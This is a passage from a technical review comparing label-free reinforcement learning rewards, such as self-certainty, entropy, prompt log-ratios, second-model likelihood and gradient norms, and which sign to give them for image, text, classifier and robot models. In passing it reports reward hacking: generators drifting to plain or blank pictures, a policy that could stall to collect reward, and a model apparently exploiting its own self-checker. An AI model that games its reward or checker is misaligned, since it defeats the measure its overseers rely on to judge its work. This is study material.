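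The results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model are much weaker. Only the gain on long TIIF-Bench prompts exceeds about 2%, and the gains on WISE and short TIIF-Bench prompts are no larger than the spread across random seeds. The WISE score is a weighted average of three parts. Realism rose from 0.547 to 0.571 and aesthetic quality from 0.553 to 0.621, but consistency with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

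Some of the descriptions show how this could happen. The instructions limited the model to 50 words and prohibited adding anything beyond the prompt. For "a photo of a computer keyboard", the original model described a laptop keyboard in black and white. After 800 steps, it wrote a long paragraph with blue numbers, thick black borders and a faint grid on a white screen. For a couch below a potted plant, the trained model put the two "underneath one another" and then placed the plant in front of the couch. Length alone cannot explain the higher reward, since each extra token adds zero or a negative number to the sum. The model was therefore learning to be less predictable, and some of the detail it added ignored the instructions.

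### Setting the sign separately for text and images

A fall in self-certainty during training on external rewards might be a side effect of improvement rather than a cause. Chen and colleagues provided better evidence with ablations that changed the reward's sign directly. They scored the results with the same four outside models, which were not used to train IRIS.

| Text tokens | Image tokens | Result |
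|---|---|---|
| Negative sign | Negative sign | Scores improve |
| Negative sign | No reward | Little effect |
| Negative sign | Positive sign | Scores drop rapidly |
| No reward | Negative sign | Similar gains at first, then rapid decline after 200 steps |
| Positive sign | Negative sign | Worse than the negative sign on both |

The third row is the strongest evidence for the negative sign in image generation. Only the sign on the image tokens changed, and the scores went from rising to falling. If self-certainty carried no information about quality, reversing its sign should not have made such a clear difference.

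The results for text tokens are more surprising, because rewarding confidence has worked for language models in mathematics. The team explains the difference by arguing that a proof needs precision, while a description written before a picture benefits from exploring possibilities. Text confidence also seems to matter mainly through its effect on the image, since rewarding uncertainty in the text alone achieved little.

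Chen and colleagues tried one more variation, which shows the danger of the reward. Self-certainty is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, so training can lower it directly by gradient ascent on its negative, with no need for reinforcement learning. After a few hundred steps of this, the model produced meaningless images. The reward is highest when every token is equally likely, and a picture made of random tokens is noise. (Agents that seek surprise can fall into a similar trap.)

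GRPO is safer than direct ascent because it uses the reward only to choose among pictures the model has drawn. If all eight pictures show a recognizable cat, the most uncertain one does too. Direct ascent can instead flatten every next-token distribution at once. But each GRPO update also makes the next eight pictures more uncertain, so GRPO slows the movement toward noise but doesn't rule it out.

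### Conflicting evidence from the same generator

In *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B with the same kinds of external reward and found the opposite trend. Training lowered the entropy of the image tokens. Pictures with higher average entropy got lower rewards, as did prompts whose pictures varied more in entropy. Descriptions with higher entropy also led to worse pictures. By these measurements, the sign should be positive for both text and images.

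Several differences might account for the conflict. Song and colleagues measured entropy rather than self-certainty, and the two measures do not always agree. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding high entropy worked less well than rewarding low self-certainty. The models also differ in size, and IRIS helped the 7-billion-parameter version much less. Song and colleagues also pooled results from different prompts and descriptions, so their correlations may partly reflect how hard each request was. None of these explanations has been tested directly. The sign-flip experiment remains better evidence about what to reward, but the claim that better image models are less confident seems unreliable as a general rule.

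There is also evidence that uncertainty helps in some parts of a picture and not in others. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* got better results by sampling more randomly in plain, low-entropy areas and less randomly in complex, high-entropy ones. A single score for the whole picture cannot distinguish between these areas, and the negative sign rewards a richly detailed background and a garbled hand alike.

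### Flattening a model for creative writing

For text, the strongest case for rewarding uncertainty is creative writing by aligned models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions and suit human preferences. That tuning can make a model repetitive. One explanation is "typicality bias": the reward models used in alignment give familiar text higher scores, so alignment makes typical responses more likely and good but unusual ones less likely.

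*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind IRIS) uses one exponent, $\alpha$, to either sharpen or flatten a model's distribution. Its target is the power distribution that Talwar and colleagues also studied, with $\alpha$ above 1 for reasoning and 0.5 for creative writing. An exponent of 0.5 takes the square root of the probabilities, which would restore their original proportions if alignment had exactly squared them.

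The training method is not GRPO. Leaving out a formatting penalty and a correction for slightly outdated samples, it minimizes

$$\left(\log Z'(q) + \frac{1}{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) - \frac{\alpha}{|o|}\log \pi_0(o \mid q)\right)^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $Z'(q)$ is a learned number for each prompt. The loss is zero when the new probabilities match the target, apart from a factor that depends only on length. Without this correction for length, sharpening favors very short responses, and flattening favors long, repetitive ones.

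With $\alpha = 4$, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 25.0% to 42.2%, close to the 42.4% that GRPO reached with true answers. For creative writing, the team trained four aligned models on 300 prompts for poems, stories and jokes, and tested them on 200 others with 30 responses to each. Diversity was one minus the average similarity between responses to the same prompt, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. Another language model, Qwen3-plus, judged the quality of poems and stories on ten criteria, including imagery, emotional complexity and surprise. It judged jokes on relevance, comic technique and how funny they were.

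| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after | Quality at higher temperature, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.2286 | 0.3311 | 0.4953 | 0.5136 | 0.4843 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.2082 | 0.2513 | 0.5650 | 0.5763 | 0.5645 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1930 | 0.2217 | 0.6182 | 0.6299 | 0.5971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.1898 | 0.2170 | 0.6149 | 0.6537 | 0.6074 |

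Both measures improved for all four models. The diversity gains are unsurprising, since flattening is meant to produce them. The quality gains are small but more informative, because raising the temperature also increased diversity but lowered quality every time. Flattening whole responses therefore had a different effect from adding randomness at each token.

Flattening must have left the aligned models with useful abilities, such as following instructions, because the pretrained versions of the same models scored far lower on quality, between 0.42 and 0.53. PowerFlow warns that flattening could also bring back harmful content that alignment had suppressed.

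The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about the sign. The judge was a language model whose criteria include surprise, and it was made by the developer of three of the four models it judged. The comparison also lacks a model trained on creative writing with $\alpha$ above 1, so it shows that flattening helped but not that sharpening would have hurt, whereas IRIS tested both directions.

### What negating the reward does

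The power distribution makes it possible to work out exactly what a change of sign does. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that holds the model near its original state, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) \propto \pi_0(o \mid q)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

Let the reward be the original model's log-probability for the whole response, $r(o) = \log \pi_0(o \mid q)$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $\pi_0^{1/\beta}$, and multiplying it by $\pi_0$ gives a power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, as the PowerFlow team point out. Negating the reward turns the factor into $\pi_0^{-1/\beta}$, so

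$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Suppose a model can give three responses, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The two signs then have these targets:

| $\beta$ | $\alpha$, positive sign | Target probabilities | $\alpha$, negative sign | Target probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.89, 0.11, under 0.01 | −1 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.67 |

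Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the effect of the positive sign, but it changes the kind of effect the negative sign has. At $\beta = 2$, the negative sign flattens the distribution but keeps the order of the responses. At $\beta = 1$, it makes every response equally likely, and at $\beta = 0.5$, it makes the original model's least likely response the most likely one. Anyone who proposes rewarding uncertainty therefore also needs to specify how strongly to reward it.

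This is worse in real models, because they can produce far more bad responses than good ones. Suppose 1,000 good responses share 99% of the probability equally, and a billion nonsensical ones share the other 1% equally. Each good response has a probability of 0.00099, and each nonsensical one has $10^{-11}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the good responses get a total weight of $1{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.00099} \approx 31$, and the nonsensical ones get $10^9 \times \sqrt{10^{-11}} \approx 3{,}162$. The target now puts about 99% of its probability on nonsensical responses, even though each good response is still more likely than any nonsensical one.

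This is a reason to expect trouble from flattening the distribution of a model that often produces nonsense, and PowerFlow applies flattening only to aligned models for much the same reason. Its successful runs probably also depend on not matching the target distribution across all possible text. It trains with a low learning rate on responses sampled from the model at a reduced temperature, so most of the nonsense never appears.

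Dividing the log-probability by length changes the strength again. He et al. derive the first update for the positive version of this reward, which amounts to an exponent of $1 + 1/(\beta|o|)$. With the negative sign, the exponent is $1 - 1/(\beta|o|)$. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is 0.5 for a 200-token response, 0 for a 100-token response and −1 for a 50-token response. The same $\beta$ can therefore flatten the probabilities of long responses and reverse the order of short ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which in effect gives each prompt its own $\beta$.

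These formulas do not apply exactly to IRIS, which rewards self-certainty rather than log-probability. But the same concern about strength has led other researchers to aim for a particular amount of uncertainty in image generators. *STAGE* (2025) notes that a higher sampling temperature enriches a picture but makes its structure less accurate, and its entropy reward encourages the model to stay about as uncertain as the original model. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) sets a target entropy and adjusts a bonus during training, raising it when entropy is too low and cutting it when too high. Both methods measure quality with external rewards, so neither relies on uncertainty alone.

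### Opposite signs in self-play

Some systems reward uncertainty in one model and agreement in another. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, tries to answer them. Neither gets any problems or answers from people.

The solver attempts each new problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the challenger's reward, before a penalty for writing similar problems, is

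$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

The challenger's reward is 0 when all ten of the solver's answers agree, 1 when five agree, and 0.2 when all ten differ. The challenger therefore gets more reward for making the solver unsure, but only up to a point, because a problem that produces ten different answers may be impossible or badly written. The solver then trains on the problems where three to seven answers agreed, using the ordinary majority-vote reward with a positive sign.

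The two rewards are compatible because a problem and its answer serve different purposes. There are many good practice problems, but the solver learns little from an easy one, because all its advantages are zero when every attempt agrees. Huang and colleagues support the choice of one half with a theoretical bound on how much the solver can learn. The bound is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, so it is largest when $\hat p = 0.5$.

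On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. Training the solver on problems from an untrained challenger raised it to only 45.0%, so teaching the challenger to seek uncertainty accounted for most of the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained challenger added only 1.6 points over the untrained one. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a related design, in which one model proposes coding tasks that it can learn from and then solves them.

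A drawback of this arrangement is that the solver's most common answer became less reliable as the challenger found harder problems. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the problems against answers from GPT-4o, and the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% after the first round to 63% after the third. The reward for uncertainty gradually weakened the evidence behind the reward for agreement. The limit of three to seven matching answers helps control this, and removing it lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%.

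Uncertainty can also be the wrong measure of a useful problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, argues that the challenger's reward "captures only how confused the solver is". The adapted system is supposed to teach tool use, but a confusing question may give the solver no reason to use its tools. Creative writing is harder still for this approach, because R-Zero needs answers that it can compare. Thirty good poems on the same subject would all differ, and the formula would count those differences as a failure to agree.

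## The case for replacing the signal instead of choosing its sign

Rewarding confidence and rewarding uncertainty both assume that confidence correlates with quality, either positively or negatively. If confidence mostly measures a confound, neither sign will help, so some researchers have looked for a different signal. The clearest evidence for replacing the signal comes from image generators that work by removing noise. One team rewarded confidence in these generators, and another then worked out what that confidence was measuring.

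### Rewarding an image model for recovering noise

These generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over several steps, estimating at each step what noise to remove. They produce no tokens, so there are no token probabilities from which to compute confidence. Seungwook Kim and Minsu Cho found another way to score it in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, which introduces a method called SOLACE. The method takes a finished picture $z_0$ (in the compressed form the model works with), mixes in fresh noise $\epsilon$, and has the model estimate that noise:

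$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad S = -\log\big(\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon, \epsilon) + \delta\big)$$

Here $t$ sets the amount of noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate given the prompt, MSE is the mean squared error, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The reward averages this score over several noise levels, with eight noise samples at each. The reward is higher when the error is smaller, so the sign is positive. GRPO then compares 16 pictures for each prompt.

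Kim and Cho expected a model trained on huge numbers of real pictures to recover noise more accurately from pictures that look real and fit the prompt. To test this, they generated pictures in 10 steps without guidance (a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence), 10 steps with guidance, and 20 steps with guidance. Confidence rose along with visual quality. However, the test compared different ways of generating pictures, whereas GRPO compares pictures the model generated in the same way for the same prompt. The test therefore has the same weakness as a correlation measured across easy and hard mathematics questions.

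SOLACE reportedly raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colors and positions, from 0.65 to 0.71. The model's score for rendering requested text rose from 0.61 to 0.67. In a user study, 40 participants preferred the trained model's pictures more often than the original's, both for visual appeal and for matching the prompt. Scores from automatic predictors of human preference hardly changed. On FLUX.1-Dev, a larger generator, the text-rendering score rose from 0.61 to 0.65, while the GenEval score stayed at 0.66.

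Some of the failures suggest which kinds of images earn a high reward. When Kim and Cho trained on all the denoising steps, the model began producing blank or textureless pictures, in which added noise is very easy to recognize. They avoided this by training on only the last 60% of the steps. Even then, increasing the group size from 16 to 32 lowered GenEval to 0.61 and text rendering to 0.51, both below the untrained model's scores.

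### What the confidence score measures

*CANDOR* later tested this kind of confidence on the comparison that GRPO makes. It used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 16 pictures for each test prompt, scored every picture with the benchmark's own evaluator, and computed the within-group concordance. It measured a picture's complexity by its file size as a PNG, because simple pictures compress better.

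Within a group, confidence correlated with complexity at −0.75 on GenEval and −0.74 on the text-rendering prompts. Its concordance with correctness was 0.48 on GenEval and 0.51 on text rendering, so it ranked pictures by correctness about as well as a coin toss. Negating confidence would give 0.52 and 0.49. File size alone scored 0.53 and 0.50, so rewarding complexity would be no better than rewarding simplicity.

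The score also barely depends on the prompt. Within each group, confidence computed with an empty prompt had a correlation of 0.999 with confidence computed with the actual prompt. This makes sense because the prompt barely helps the model recover noise. On a fixed set of pictures, the average log error was −0.9834 without the prompt and −1.0035 with it, which means the prompt reduced the error by only about 2%. Differences in complexity have a much larger effect on the score.

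One result slightly favors the positive sign. On the training prompts, with the weaker guidance used in training, concordance was 0.550 for GenEval and 0.522 for text. But the correlation with complexity was still −0.72 and −0.65, respectively. A model rewarded this way can score higher by drawing a more accurate picture or a plainer one, and drawing a plainer one raises the score much more reliably.

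### Canceling the difficulty

*CANDOR* keeps the noise-recovery test but runs it twice on the same noisy picture, once with the prompt $c$ and once with the empty prompt $\varnothing$. The reward comes from the difference between the log errors:

$$D = \log \mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \mathrm{MSE}(c)$$

Suppose a picture's complexity multiplies both errors by the same factor $k$, so that $\mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing) = k\,e_\varnothing$ and $\mathrm{MSE}(c) = k\,e_c$. Then

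$$D = (\log k + \log e_\varnothing) - (\log k + \log e_c) = \log\frac{e_\varnothing}{e_c}$$

and the complexity is gone. What remains is how much the prompt helped. (The full formula adds $\delta$ to each error, so the cancellation is exact only when $\delta$ is negligible.)

Suppose one prompt has three pictures, with difficulty factors of 1, 2 and 4, and the prompt cuts the error by 5% for a wrong picture and by 20% for a correct one. These effects are far larger than the real ones, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

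| Picture | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | Confidence | Log-ratio $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, wrong | 0.10 | 0.095 | 2.35 | 0.05 |
| Moderately complex, correct | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.22 |
| Very complex, wrong | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Rewarding confidence favors the plain wrong picture, and rewarding uncertainty favors the very complex wrong one. Both signs have a concordance of 0.5. The log-ratio ranks the correct picture first and gives the two wrong ones the same score, even though one is four times as difficult as the other.

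In the team's measurements on real pictures, the log-ratio had a concordance of 0.60 on GenEval and 0.63 on text rendering. Its correlation with complexity was only 0.12 and 0.11, and controlling for complexity changed neither concordance. Adding the original confidence score lowered the concordances to 0.57 and 0.60. The reference can be an empty prompt or an unrelated prompt from the same benchmark, which worked about as well.

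The log-ratio still has a sign, which rests on the assumption that a prompt helps the model more when the picture matches it. Classifiers built from diffusion models use the same idea. The reward can be read as an estimate of $\log p(z_0 \mid c) - \log p(z_0)$, or how much more likely the prompt makes the picture. The team treats this only as motivation, because a denoising error gives a bound on a likelihood and the difference between two bounds need not be close to the true difference. The concordance, which they measured with labels, is better support for the sign, although the log-ratio still ranks the wrong picture higher in about four pairs out of ten.

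### Training on the log-ratio

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward alone for 2,000 iterations. They also used their own recipe to train a model on the original confidence score, changing only the reward, and evaluated the public SOLACE model. File sizes are averages in KiB.

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | File size, GenEval | File size, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
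| Before training | 0.687 | 0.626 | 334 | 377 |
| Public SOLACE model | 0.692 | 0.626 | Not reported | Not reported |
| The team's own run on confidence | 0.474 | 0.446 | 213 | 203 |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 374 | 418 |

The run that used confidence as its reward failed in the way the offline analysis predicts. Its pictures became much simpler, and it scored below the untrained model on every metric the team used. The public SOLACE model did not decline like this, so the reward doesn't always do such damage. But the public model showed little benefit here, with a GenEval gain of 0.005 compared with the 0.06 that Kim and Cho reported.

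It is unclear why the two runs on confidence ended so differently, since the *CANDOR* team matched the settings reported for SOLACE. One difference in the described methods is that SOLACE tests every picture in a group with the same noise samples, while the *CANDOR* team drew new ones for each picture. Drawing new samples should mostly add random error, which seems unlikely to push a model steadily toward plain pictures. Small differences in implementation may be enough to explain the results, since SOLACE collapsed easily under other settings.

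CANDOR's own gains are clearest for text. GenEval improved only slightly, and the pictures became somewhat more complex than before, so the reward may not be entirely free of the old confound. The team also checked two less flattering explanations for the gains:

- Guidance works by exaggerating the difference between predictions with and without the prompt, so training on the log-ratio might just imitate stronger guidance. The untrained model's best scores across five guidance settings were 0.690 on GenEval and 0.644 on text. Stronger guidance could therefore account for little of the text gain.
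- A model could increase the log-ratio by getting worse at recovering noise without the prompt. On a fixed set of pictures, the trained model was slightly better at this than the original.

During training, CANDOR's log-ratio and the confidence score gave the same picture advantages of opposite sign 49% of the time. If CANDOR had only reversed the sign of confidence, they would have disagreed every time. The observed rate is close to the 50% expected if the two rewards were unrelated. CANDOR's fix therefore differs from that of IRIS, which negates self-certainty in a different kind of image generator.

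All of these results come from one base model. The method also needs a model that can make predictions without a prompt, as most current image generators can.

### Likelihood under a second model

For language models, one replacement is to have a different model read the response. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response for being likely under a second model, which they call the verifier. The verifier is given no answer key and writes no critique. It processes the response once, and each token's reward is the log-probability the verifier gives it. (The paper's abstract and main text define "cross-model entropy" with opposite signs, but in both cases the likelier response earns more.)

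Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts. They then had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting models on 805 other prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons. One of them won 44.0% against a version of the same model trained on preference data. Gorbett and Shirazi call that a match, but it is closer to a narrow loss.

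The paper's most useful experiment kept one small Qwen model as the generator and changed the verifier. A verifier with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, still produced a 55.8% win rate over the original model. The rate was 63.0% with a copy of the generator as the verifier and 70.0% with a larger Gemma model. Rewarding the model's own likelihood, with the usual positive sign, therefore achieved about half of the improvement over random weights, and using a different model as the verifier added the other half.

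The mathematics shows that the old preference for confidence is still there. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier, the expected log-likelihood of a whole response is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\phi(o \mid q)\big] = -H(\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

The first term rewards the model for having low entropy, and the second rewards it for resembling the verifier. Suppose the verifier gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A model that copies those probabilities has an expected reward of −0.90, while one that always gives the first response gets $\log 0.60 = -0.51$. The best policy under this reward is to always give the response the verifier rates most probable. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see the model collapse to a single response, but they trained for only one pass through the prompts. They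 also used a token-by-token version of the reward, for which the identity is not exact, and set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the model near its original state.

With a second model, the correct sign also depends on which model is used. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well a second model's surprise at an answer predicts that the answer is wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer was more surprising than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the answering model's own entropy. But when a Qwen model read a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions, the figure fell to 42%, so the sign was backwards. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the models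 had the same gaps in knowledge. The figure for the Mistral model's own entropy was 85%.

Those percentages compare one answer per question across many questions, so they don't show how well the signal ranks several answers to the same question. A likely response may also be full of familiar padding. A Qwen model asked for the capital of Australia originally answered "Canberra" in one correct sentence. After training on the second model's likelihood, it incorrectly added that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

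Measuring agreement among models avoids the problem of wording by comparing only final answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tunes a model on its own solutions whose answers match the consensus of other models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the main mathematics benchmark by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when the model used its own majority answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage disappeared on MATH500, where the other models' consensus added 8.5 points and the model's own majority added 9.0. Maximizing agreement in this way assumes that different models make different mistakes.

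### The size of the gradient

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes VIGOR, a reward based on the gradient of a response's average negative log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient shows how the parameters would have to change to make the response more likely. Responses with smaller gradients get a higher reward. The reasoning is that a small gradient means the response already fits the model well and that training on it will be smooth. A response can meet both conditions and still be wrong, so the choice of sign still depends on the assumption that better answers have smaller gradients.

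The assumption is closer to rewarding confidence than it looks. At a single position, the gradient with respect to the model's raw token scores is the vector of token probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the token drawn and 0 everywhere else. Its length is 0.014 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, but 0.71 if it gave each of them 0.50. Confident choices therefore tend to produce small gradients. When Wen and colleagues measured the gradient in only the model's output layer, average accuracy in mathematics was 69.5%, compared with 69.8% for the whole model, so the other layers seem to add little.

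The signal also depended on response length, a confound that neither sign could fix. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel out, so averaging over more tokens gives a smaller gradient. Responses of about 250 tokens had an average gradient size of 180, and those of about 1,000 tokens had 90. Rewarding small gradients would therefore favor long answers, and rewarding large ones would favor short answers. Wen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gradient size by the square root of the response length, which gives about 2,850 in both cases.

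Without this correction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses kept getting longer, and it scored 0.08% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% with the correction. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only about 1.5 points on average. Training rewarded smaller gradients both with and without the correction, so the confound, not the sign, caused the smaller model's collapse.

In mathematics, there is good evidence for the sign of the corrected signal. Early in training, the team ranked eight responses to each problem by the size of their corrected gradients and checked the answers. After 10 training steps, the responses with the smallest gradients were correct 70.5% of the time and those with the largest 52.7%, and accuracy fell at every rank from smallest to largest. Most of the evidence for a second model's likelihood lacks this kind of comparison between responses to the same prompt.

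Trained with VIGOR on the MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5% with Intuitor's self-certainty reward and 67.1% with true answers. The gradients account for only part of the lead over Intuitor. VIGOR also replaces raw scores with ranks, which keeps a few extreme values from dominating the update, and doing the same for Intuitor raised its average to 68.0%. In a smaller experiment that trained on programming problems, VIGOR scored 23.6% on code, below Intuitor's 25.4%. The team attributes this to the fact that a program's correctness often depends on the choice of algorithm, which the gradient may not reflect.

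### Asking the model to check its own answer

Checking whether the answer is right is the replacement that depends least on a correlation with correctness. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reaching 46 from 3, 7 and 25 takes some searching, but checking $25 + 3 \times 7$ takes only one multiplication and one addition. A model may therefore be able to check solutions it often fails to find.

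Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, then received a second prompt to check the numbers used and the result, and to output "True" or "False". It earned the reward if it output "True". Both models were more accurate on new puzzles with this reward than with sequence log-probability as the reward.

The obvious choice of sign here depends on the model using "True" as intended, to mean that the answer is correct. Around step 200, the share of rewards that agreed with the real answers dropped, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checker. The share then recovered and settled above one half.

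That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If 80% of the expressions were correct, a checker that always answered "True" would be right 80% of the time, but every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The stronger evidence is that the true success rate kept rising throughout, even while the checker was getting worse.

The wording of the checking prompt also mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two prompts that He and colleagues tried. That prompt told the model to reject any empty or invalid expression immediately and not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned version of the model improved with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

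## Whether the medium or the task decides the sign

Rewarding confidence helped in mathematics, while rewarding uncertainty helped an image generator and several creative-writing models. Chen and colleagues suggest as a general rule that higher self-certainty benefits objective reasoning and lower self-certainty benefits subjective tasks such as generating pictures. If the rule held, developers could choose the sign from a description of the task.

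Comparing mathematics with picture generation cannot test the rule, because the two also differ in medium, model and standard of success. Cases that separate the medium from whether the task has right answers are more informative, such as image tasks with right answers and writing tasks without them.

### Image classifiers

A classifier that identifies the object in a photograph works with images, but its answers are right or wrong. Its accuracy usually drops on photographs that differ from those it was trained on, such as noisy ones. Tent, a method from 2021, adapts the classifier to the new images without labels by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which amounts to the positive sign. It does this by gradient descent on the entropy, without reinforcement learning.

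In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) tested Tent on two classifiers with images changed in 15 ways. The classifiers adapted either to each kind of change separately or to a mix in which the kind of change kept shifting. The table gives accuracy for Tent and for AdaDEM, the team's repaired version.

| Classifier | Method | One kind at a time | Shifting kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
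| ResNet50 | No adaptation | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| ResNet50 | Tent | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet50 | AdaDEM | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | No adaptation | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Tent | 53.1% | 58.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | AdaDEM | 61.5% | 63.2% |

Rewarding confidence therefore works for images in three of the four cases and achieves nothing in the fourth. Ma and colleagues traced Tent's weaknesses to two faults, one of which is that an image has less influence as its prediction approaches certainty. With two classes, the push on the favored class's raw score is $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is that class's probability. The push is 0.22 at $p = 0.8$, but only 0.05 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.999. They consider the most certain predictions the most reliable, so AdaDEM rescales the push to give those predictions more weight.

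The other fault is a drift toward a few easy classes. Suppose a classifier classifies one cat and one dog, giving the correct class a probability of 90% each time. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The entropies are the same if it gives "cat" a probability of 90% for both animals, so Tent's objective doesn't favor the first outcome. But the average of the two predictions has an entropy of 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. AdaDEM raises the entropy of the average prediction by penalizing classes that the classifier has been predicting too often. Some earlier methods did something similar but assumed that all classes were equally common.

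So even this simple task needs both signs. The classifier should be confident about each image but varied across images.

### Robots

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, used self-certainty to train a robot policy, the model that chooses a robot's actions, on simulated household tasks such as finding a mug and picking it up. At each step, the policy assigns probabilities to 20 possible actions. The reward combines task success, weighted 10, with self-certainty at every step, weighted 0.1. The reward is not label-free, because it includes task success, but the team measured what self-certainty added.

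| Task | Success reward only | With self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Find a named object | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Find an object from its use, such as something to sit on | 79.7% | 89.7% |

The largest gain came on the third task, which was not in the policy's original training. The middle column has the same figures the team lists for FLaRe, an earlier method, so other differences between the two projects may explain part of the gain.

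Self-certainty has a small weight in the reward, but it accumulates over steps. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.905 and the other 19 a probability of 0.005 each has a self-certainty of 2.04, which adds about 0.2 to the reward per step. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, 49 such steps add as much as completing the task. A robot could in principle increase its reward by stalling in familiar situations. That does not seem to have happened here, because a score that also counts speed rose on all three tasks. However, Yong and colleagues found that performance collapsed when the weight on self-certainty was too large, and they did not try the negative sign.

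### Questions about pictures, sound and video

*TTRV* (2025) adapts vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to unlabeled questions. It rewards each answer according to its share of the model's samples and adds an entropy term to control how the answers converge. But Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) point out in *Beyond Majority Vote* that this term cancels in GRPO. Every response in the group receives the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes the term and leaves only the reward for vote share.

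The method had substantially improved object recognition when the model could choose from four labels. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki removed the choices and asked two models to name the main object themselves. The reward lowered accuracy on 11 of 12 tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 26.2% to 16.2%. The share of these photographs that the model named correctly in at least one of 32 samples also fell, from 61.5% to 36.6%, so training had removed correct answers that the model used to give.

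One of the photographs shows a hummingbird. Before training, the model answered "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird" in 4. After training, it answered "bird" in all 32. Naming an object in a photograph is an objective task, so the rule calls for the positive sign, but training with that sign made the model worse. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki got better results by adding a judge's scores, but they trained the judge on labeled examples from other datasets.

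Work on sound and video also favors agreement and confidence. *AQA-TTRL* (2025) uses majority voting for questions about audio and weights each question by $e^c$, where $c$ is the majority's share of the samples, so the weight rises from 1.65 at 50% agreement to 2.72 at 100%. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) weights each vote by $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the response's average token entropy. *Self-Improvement for Audio Large Language Model using Unlabeled Speech* (2025) has a minus sign in its advantage formula because its score is lower for better transcripts, so the minus sign does not reward uncertainty.

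### The results side by side

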